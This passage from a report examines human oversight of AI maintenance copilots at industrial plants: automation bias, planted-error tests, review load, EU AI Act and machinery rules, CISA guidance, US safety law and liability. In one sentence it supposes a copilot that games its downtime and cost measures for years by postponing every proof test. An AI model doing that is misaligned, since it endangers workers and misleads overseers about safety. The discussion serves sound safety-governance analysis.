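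Software can also hide the draft until the supervisor has recorded her own judgement. She might look at the trend and repair history and write "worn bearing, within a month" before the copilot's diagnosis appears. The pathologists' reluctance to change their first assessment suggests that this would reduce automation bias but also lead her to reject some good advice. When she and the copilot disagree, the station could require a hand-held reading to help decide between them. This method suits diagnoses better than isolation lists, because for an isolation list she would have to write her own list of valves from the drawing. That effort is worthwhile when a crew will open equipment.

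Planted errors are draft orders that contain a deliberate mistake, such as a missing outlet valve. They measure what share of mistakes the supervisor catches, which ordinary records can't do because nobody knows how many real mistakes she missed. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Ten planted errors in a month are too few to judge her by. Catching eight of them is consistent with a true catch rate from 44% to 97% (at 95% confidence), while catching 48 of 60 over six months narrows the range to 68% to 89%.

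The work system must be unable to issue a planted order, and the engineer who planted it should tell the supervisor it was a test as soon as she has decided whether to approve it. The planted mistakes should resemble the copilot's real ones. If they are all obvious, such as a pump number that doesn't exist, the measured catch rate will be too high.

The number of drafts a supervisor can check depends on how long each review takes. If she has 67 hours a month for drafts, the copilot should send her at most 200 that need a full check, which allows about 20 minutes for each. The station can take low-risk jobs, such as hand-held readings, out of her queue. A person should decide which of the remaining orders wait. The alarm limits and the formaldehyde simulator results support keeping the load down, but they don't establish how many work orders are too many.

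Refusal rates are easy to measure but hard to interpret. If 5% of 200 draft orders are dangerous and the supervisor catches 80% of those, she should refuse at least eight drafts, or 4%. If she refuses only one, the copilot may be much better than expected, or she may be approving orders without reading them. Planted errors can help show which is true. The site should not make the refusal rate a target, because she could meet it by refusing harmless orders.

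Inspecting the machine gives the supervisor evidence that did not pass through the copilot. Support for this remedy comes from cases rather than controlled experiments. On the mirror-coating machine, separate X-ray measurements found errors that the agent's records had caused. Hand-held readings for 200 orders, at ten minutes each, would take 33 hours a month, so the station may have to reserve them for jobs where a mistake could injure someone or stop the boiler.

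Telling people about automation bias may also help. In the flight simulation with crews, participants who learned about it and were encouraged to verify the automation did better than those who did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. Telling a supervisor that "this copilot omitted an isolation in 12 of its last 1,000 drafts" would be more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

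### Comparison with people who work alone

People working without AI also miss faults and forget valves, so adding a copilot may make a system safer even if the supervisor often misses the copilot's mistakes. The invented figures below show how.

| Who drafts 1,000 orders | Dangerous drafts | Share the supervisor catches | Dangerous orders that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 30 | 80% | 6 |
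| Copilot | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Copilot, with weaker review | 10 | 30% | 7 |

The copilot can be the safer choice even though the supervisor catches a smaller share of its mistakes, so evidence of automation bias isn't enough to decide whether a plant should use one. By the same figures, a copilot with a third of the planners' error rate can also make the plant less safe if review becomes weak enough.

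Human review can make results worse than the AI's alone. At Siemens, the AI system alone reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, compared with 88.6% for workers who saw its score without a heatmap. Workers with heatmaps reached 96.3%. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either kind of help improved on unaided inspection. In the nursing experiment, which included cases without AI, neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better in every case.

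A fair comparison would give the same jobs to people alone, to the AI system alone, and to people using it. It would count misuse (accepting wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting right advice), as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines them. It would also count problems that both the person and the AI system missed, and grade errors by severity, so that a wrong gasket does not count the same as a missing isolation. Participants should already have used the system for months, so that trust and loss of skill have had time to develop.

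The comparison should report results for wrong advice separately, because an average can hide them. The most experienced radiologists were 82.3% accurate when the AI system's advice was right and 45.5% accurate when it was wrong. If these figures had stayed the same but the system had been wrong in 5% of cases instead of 30%, their average accuracy would have been about 80.5%, less than two points below their accuracy with right advice. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance for a similar reason.

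The invented station could run its own comparison by having planners draft half the orders without the copilot, which would also keep them in practice. An engineer who didn't know who had written each draft would check the approved orders against the drawings before any work began. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between dangerous mistakes in 1% of orders and in 2%, the station would need about 2,300 orders in each group. At 200 orders a month, that would take almost two years.

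## Legal duties and official guidance

A plant must meet its legal duties during the two years such a comparison would take. In the European Union, those duties depend largely on whether the copilot is a "safety component" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. A copilot that meets the definition is usually "high-risk", which means the plant may use it but must meet extra requirements for testing, records and human oversight. In the United States, older safety rules apply whether or not the plant uses AI, and the main official guidance on AI in OT is voluntary.

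### What counts as a safety component

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in running water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if it passes either of two tests:

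- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new definition as narrower, which is true of the purpose test because the provider, usually the supplier, determines the intended purpose. The amended Act also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. But the old definition already included the failure test, and the new Article 6(1b) applies that test despite the exclusion. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by selling a copilot as an efficiency tool if its failure would endanger a crew.

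The Act doesn't define how direct the danger must be. The European Commission proposed a fairly strict reading in draft guidelines in May, before the amendment. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft covers only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only if national authorities have designated the operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The Annex III entry doesn't mention designation, but under the draft the same copilot could be high-risk at a large gas network and unregulated at a small one.

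The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them and that they won't be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

The high-risk rules for Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date doesn't depend on whether technical standards are ready. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. It is unclear whether replacing a copilot's language model or retraining its failure predictor counts as a significant design change, so a plant that expects to update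 its copilot every few months shouldn't rely on the exemption.

### Narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III, if they pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers four kinds of task. The examples are invented.

| Exempt task | Example at the station |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Converting technicians' notes into standard fault codes |
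| Improving finished human work | Correcting the wording of an order that a planner has written |
| Detecting departures from past decisions, without replacing human review | Flagging an approved order that has fewer isolations than usual |
| Preparing for an assessment | Collecting test records for an engineer who is reviewing a test interval |

The provider has to document why the exemption applies and register the system. The exemption is never available if the system profiles people.

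McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to help few infrastructure operators, because a system that directly protects a gas main does more than prepare documents. Adding a human approver doesn't create an exemption either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement matters only as evidence that the task is narrow or preparatory. The Commission would also assess connected agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a supplier couldn't split a copilot into a "summariser", a "ranker" and a "drafter" and claim an exemption for each.

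### Four copilots under the definition

The table assumes that the operator is a designated critical entity.

| What the copilot does | Safety component? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks work orders | Probably not | Power to delay repairs that protect people |
| Watches a gas main for overpressure, with no other protection | Yes | An independent device that also protects the main |
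| Schedules interlock tests | Disputed | Whether an engineer fixes the dates |
| Changes a pump setting | Depends on the setting | Whether independent protection would contain a mistake |

The ranking copilot resembles two tools that the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page places outside the high-risk category. One manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure, and the other predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently. But McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft lists six safety functions, one of which is detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if ignored. The sticking gauge on Tank 912 at Buncefield was such a need. A copilot that operators relied on to find such faults would be harder to exclude from the high-risk category than one that sorts routine jobs.

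A ranking copilot can also be high-risk under the employment entry in Annex III. That entry applies if the copilot assigns jobs to technicians based on their past behaviour or scores their performance, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

A copilot that is the only monitor on a gas main is the clearest case of a high-risk system, since it is meant to prevent harm and its failure would leave the main unprotected. The Commission treats an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk but excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, not intervene. A pressure sensor can't intervene either, so being unable to intervene can't be enough to exclude a system.

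The Commission's examples for electricity conflict in a similar way. The Commission treats anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not when it gives a human operator something to check. An operator could plausibly describe the same product either way. The second example is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. A more consistent test would be whether people have another reliable way to learn of the danger. The gas main copilot is high-risk under that test, because no person is watching the main.

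The test scheduler is the hardest of the four to classify. If it postpones the test of pump A's trip from one year to three, the calculated accident frequency triples, but an accident still requires a hidden failure and a dangerous vibration to coincide. The Commission excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to potential harm, even though a wrong forecast can affect grid stability. The same reasoning would exclude the scheduler. But under the draft, controlling or supervising a system that performs a safety function is itself a safety function, and a scheduler that can leave a trip untested for years arguably does this. It would be sensible to treat the scheduler as high-risk if it can move a test date. If it only sends reminders of dates that an engineer has fixed, there is a good case for applying the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

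Whether the fourth copilot is a safety component depends more on which setting it can change than on the pump. Raising the vibration trip from 7.5 to 9.0 changes the pump's protection, so a copilot allowed to do that is a safety component on any sensible reading. A copilot that varies the pump's speed to save fuel, within limits that separate equipment enforces, probably is not. However, the Act's introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. A speed controller that the pump needs to run could fall outside that description, although its mistakes may be more dangerous than a bad ranking. Still, the Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, so it doesn't exclude every system that controls normal operation.

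### Oversight duties from December 2027

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk copilot to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The measures needed depend on the risk and the context. For the gas main copilot, a stop button alone would be dangerous because pressing it would end the only monitoring of the pressure, so the operator also needs another way to monitor the main.

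The plant, as the "deployer", has its own duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend use if the system may present a risk, and report serious incidents. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

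A supervisor who receives 600 draft orders a month but has time to check only 200 does not have the necessary support. She also lacks authority if managers penalise her for refusing orders. The Act doesn't set a maximum number of reviews or a minimum catch rate, so a plant would have to justify its own figures, for example with results from tests using planted errors.

The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. That minimum is too short for interlock maintenance. If a copilot's draft leaves pump A's trip disabled after an annual test, the error may go unnoticed until the next test, and by then the station could lawfully have deleted the log. The station should keep these logs for at least two test intervals.

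A plant can also become a provider, with the provider's duties, if its engineers change a general-purpose assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, for example by making it the only monitor on a gas main. The original supplier must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Buyers should check for that clause before they adapt a product.

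Providers and deployers of any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July the Act has made clear that they don't have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

### Self-learning safety components in machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An independent body must assess such a component before the manufacturer sells it, whereas manufacturers can assess many other machinery products themselves. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the component's safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

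A learned vibration trip that kept adapting to pump A would fall under this rule. It is less clear whether a model that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving". A narrow reading would exempt most neural networks in industrial products, because their makers usually freeze them, while a broad one would include any safety function derived from data. A supplier of a frozen model should settle this with an assessment body before designing the product.

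The July amendment also took machinery mostly outside the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months, a self-learning trip will therefore need an independent assessment before those AI-specific requirements apply. The technical standards an assessor would want to use are also unfinished.

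### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA issued its guidance on AI in operational technology with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance has four principles.

| Principle | Main advice | At the invented station |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn the risks, buy or build securely, train staff | Technicians learn how to check the copilot's vibration diagnosis |
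| Consider its use in OT | Ask whether established technology would do, protect data, question suppliers | Engineers compare the model with a simple trend alarm |
| Establish governance and assurance | Assign roles, audit, test away from live equipment first | The agent drafts orders in a copy of the work system |
| Build in oversight and failsafes | List AI components, log their activity, keep people involved, plan for failure | The shift supervisor can return to fixed alarms |

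The advice to consider established technology first is easy to overlook. For pump A, a rule that flags any 20-day rise of more than 1.0 would have caught the worn bearing without a learned model. A learned model is worth using only if it finds faults that the rule misses or raises fewer false alarms.

CISA's fictional generator case shows how a company might make that decision. The goal is 30 days' warning, and the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners all have a say. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, which it must process almost immediately and protect in storage and in transit. False alarms must be rare, and alerts must give staff enough context to act. The company would judge success by a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a common measure of how productively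 machines run.

None of those three success measures tracks safety. A copilot could improve all of them for years by postponing every proof test. A plant that copies the example should add measures such as overdue proof tests, hours of bypass and missed faults on critical machines.

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Where AI updates control logic, the plant should add points where a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the machine's state. For advisory systems, CISA suggests monitoring the recommendations. If a predictive model that normally recommends two to six hours of downtime for a pump suddenly recommends 40, a statistical check can flag the figure before a planner acts on it.

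CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control when performance or safety falls below the plant's fallback limits. It also asks operators to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real faults, as in the 500-machine example, where this comparison showed that most alarms were false.

The document states that any action taken under it is voluntary, and it doesn't override existing legal duties. A plant can't be fined merely for ignoring the four principles, but after an accident a lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. It is unknown how much weight a court would give them.

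### US rules that apply with or without AI

Binding US rules mostly cover the hazard and the work, and the employer, licensee or utility keeps the legal duty no matter which tool drafted the order.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety management (OSHA) | Processes with large amounts of listed hazardous chemicals or flammable substances | Written review of changes, and inspection and testing of equipment, including interlocks |
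| Lockout/tagout (OSHA) | Servicing of machines that could start or release energy | Isolation of energy sources, and a check that isolation has worked before work begins |
| Nuclear change control (10 CFR 50.59) | Changes to licensed nuclear plants | A documented evaluation, and the regulator's prior approval for changes that meet set criteria |
| Reliability standards (NERC) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Maintenance of protection systems, and control of changes to important computer systems |

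Process safety management would apply to a refinery like Texas City but probably not to pump A, which handles water. Before a covered plant changes its technology, equipment or procedures, it must consider the technical basis and safety effects of the change and define who authorises it. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification needs no such review. If a copilot suggests a "similar" bearing that does not meet the specification, an exempt replacement can become a change that needs review without anyone noticing.

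OSHA also requires covered plants to follow manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice when they set test intervals. Operating experience appears in that rule only as a reason to test more often, so a copilot's finding that equipment passed its past tests does not by itself justify longer intervals.

Lockout rules cover pump A. OSHA has a separate version for power generation with the same core requirements, and workers must verify that the equipment is de-energised before they start. An AI-generated isolation list can help them prepare but can't replace that check.

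A change at a nuclear plant needs the regulator's prior approval if, for example, it would more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. The licensee must also assess and manage the added risk before taking equipment out of service for maintenance. This assessment should catch combinations such as opening one pump while its standby is dismantled. A copilot could search for such combinations, but the licensee remains responsible for the result.

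NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives a scheduling agent the least discretion. Its standard for protection systems sets maximum maintenance intervals, such as six calendar years for an unmonitored protective relay and twelve for certain monitored ones. A utility can use its own performance data to set different intervals, but only for a group of at least 60 similar components, and it must keep problems to no more than 4% of them. A large utility's relays might qualify, but the invented station's two feed pumps would be too few under a similar rule.

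### Regulators' positions on AI

Nuclear and workplace regulators have so far mainly explained how existing duties apply to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan grades AI by autonomy, from systems that assist human decisions to systems that act without human intervention. The commission expects to apply more scrutiny as autonomy rises. In September 2024 it published joint principles with Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian nuclear regulator. Under these principles, developers should consider how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed.

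The two questions have to be considered together, because a copilot that only advises on isolations has low autonomy but can still cause an injury. A plant that graded its systems by autonomy alone would give such a copilot too little attention.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive says that general health and safety law already covers AI at work. It expects employers to assess the risks of any AI use that affects health and safety and to put suitable controls in place. British law sets goals more often than detailed methods, so an employer has to show that it reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. This requirement could count against a plant that used a copilot carelessly, and could one day also count against a plant that refused to use one shown to prevent injuries.

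In the United States, NERC can publish advice on AI at any time, but a new mandatory standard needs approval from the federal energy regulator. Only the standards are binding, so a supplier's claim that its product follows "NERC guidance" doesn't show that a utility using it would comply with them.

### After a signed but wrong recommendation

Suppose the copilot omits pump A's outlet valve from the isolation list. The supervisor signs the order, the permit issuer relies on the list, and hot water injures the technician. Several people and companies may be held responsible for the accident under different kinds of law.

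The employer is usually held responsible first. OSHA cites employers, not individual supervisors, for lockout failures, and an employer can't blame the software for the violation. In Britain the employer also has the main duty, but an employee who fails to take reasonable care can be prosecuted, as can a director whose neglect contributed to the offence. In such a case, the supervisor's signature matters, but so do her workload and what the copilot showed her. A record that she had two minutes to review the order suggests that responsibility lies with the managers who set that pace.

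The supplier may be liable too. A new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured technician could claim against the maker of a defective copilot without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the injury too hard to prove, a court can presume either one under certain conditions. A contract that requires the plant to "verify all outputs" may help the supplier in a dispute with the plant, but it can't remove the technician's claim. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the plant would have to rely on its contract or on other law to recover the cost of the pump.

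In the United States, workers' compensation generally prevents an injured employee from suing the employer but not from suing a supplier. Courts there haven't settled when software counts as a product, and the answer can differ between states.

The law is also unsettled on whether a supervisor's signature breaks the causal link between a defective recommendation and the injury. The supplier would argue that an independent professional made the decision. The plant would reply that the supplier sold the copilot because busy people would rely on it. The supplier's argument is stronger if the supervisor had the valve drawing and enough time to compare it with the order, and weaker if she could reasonably have checked only the copilot's summary.

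In Europe, a breach of the AI Act's oversight duties may become evidence in such cases, but the Act doesn't specify how to divide compensation. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves much of the question to national law. CISA recommends that operators, suppliers and integrators define their roles beforehand to avoid confusion over responsibility. For the invented station, the contract should state who maintains the list of isolations that the copilot uses, who must report a known error in it and how quickly, and who keeps the version of the model that drafted the order.
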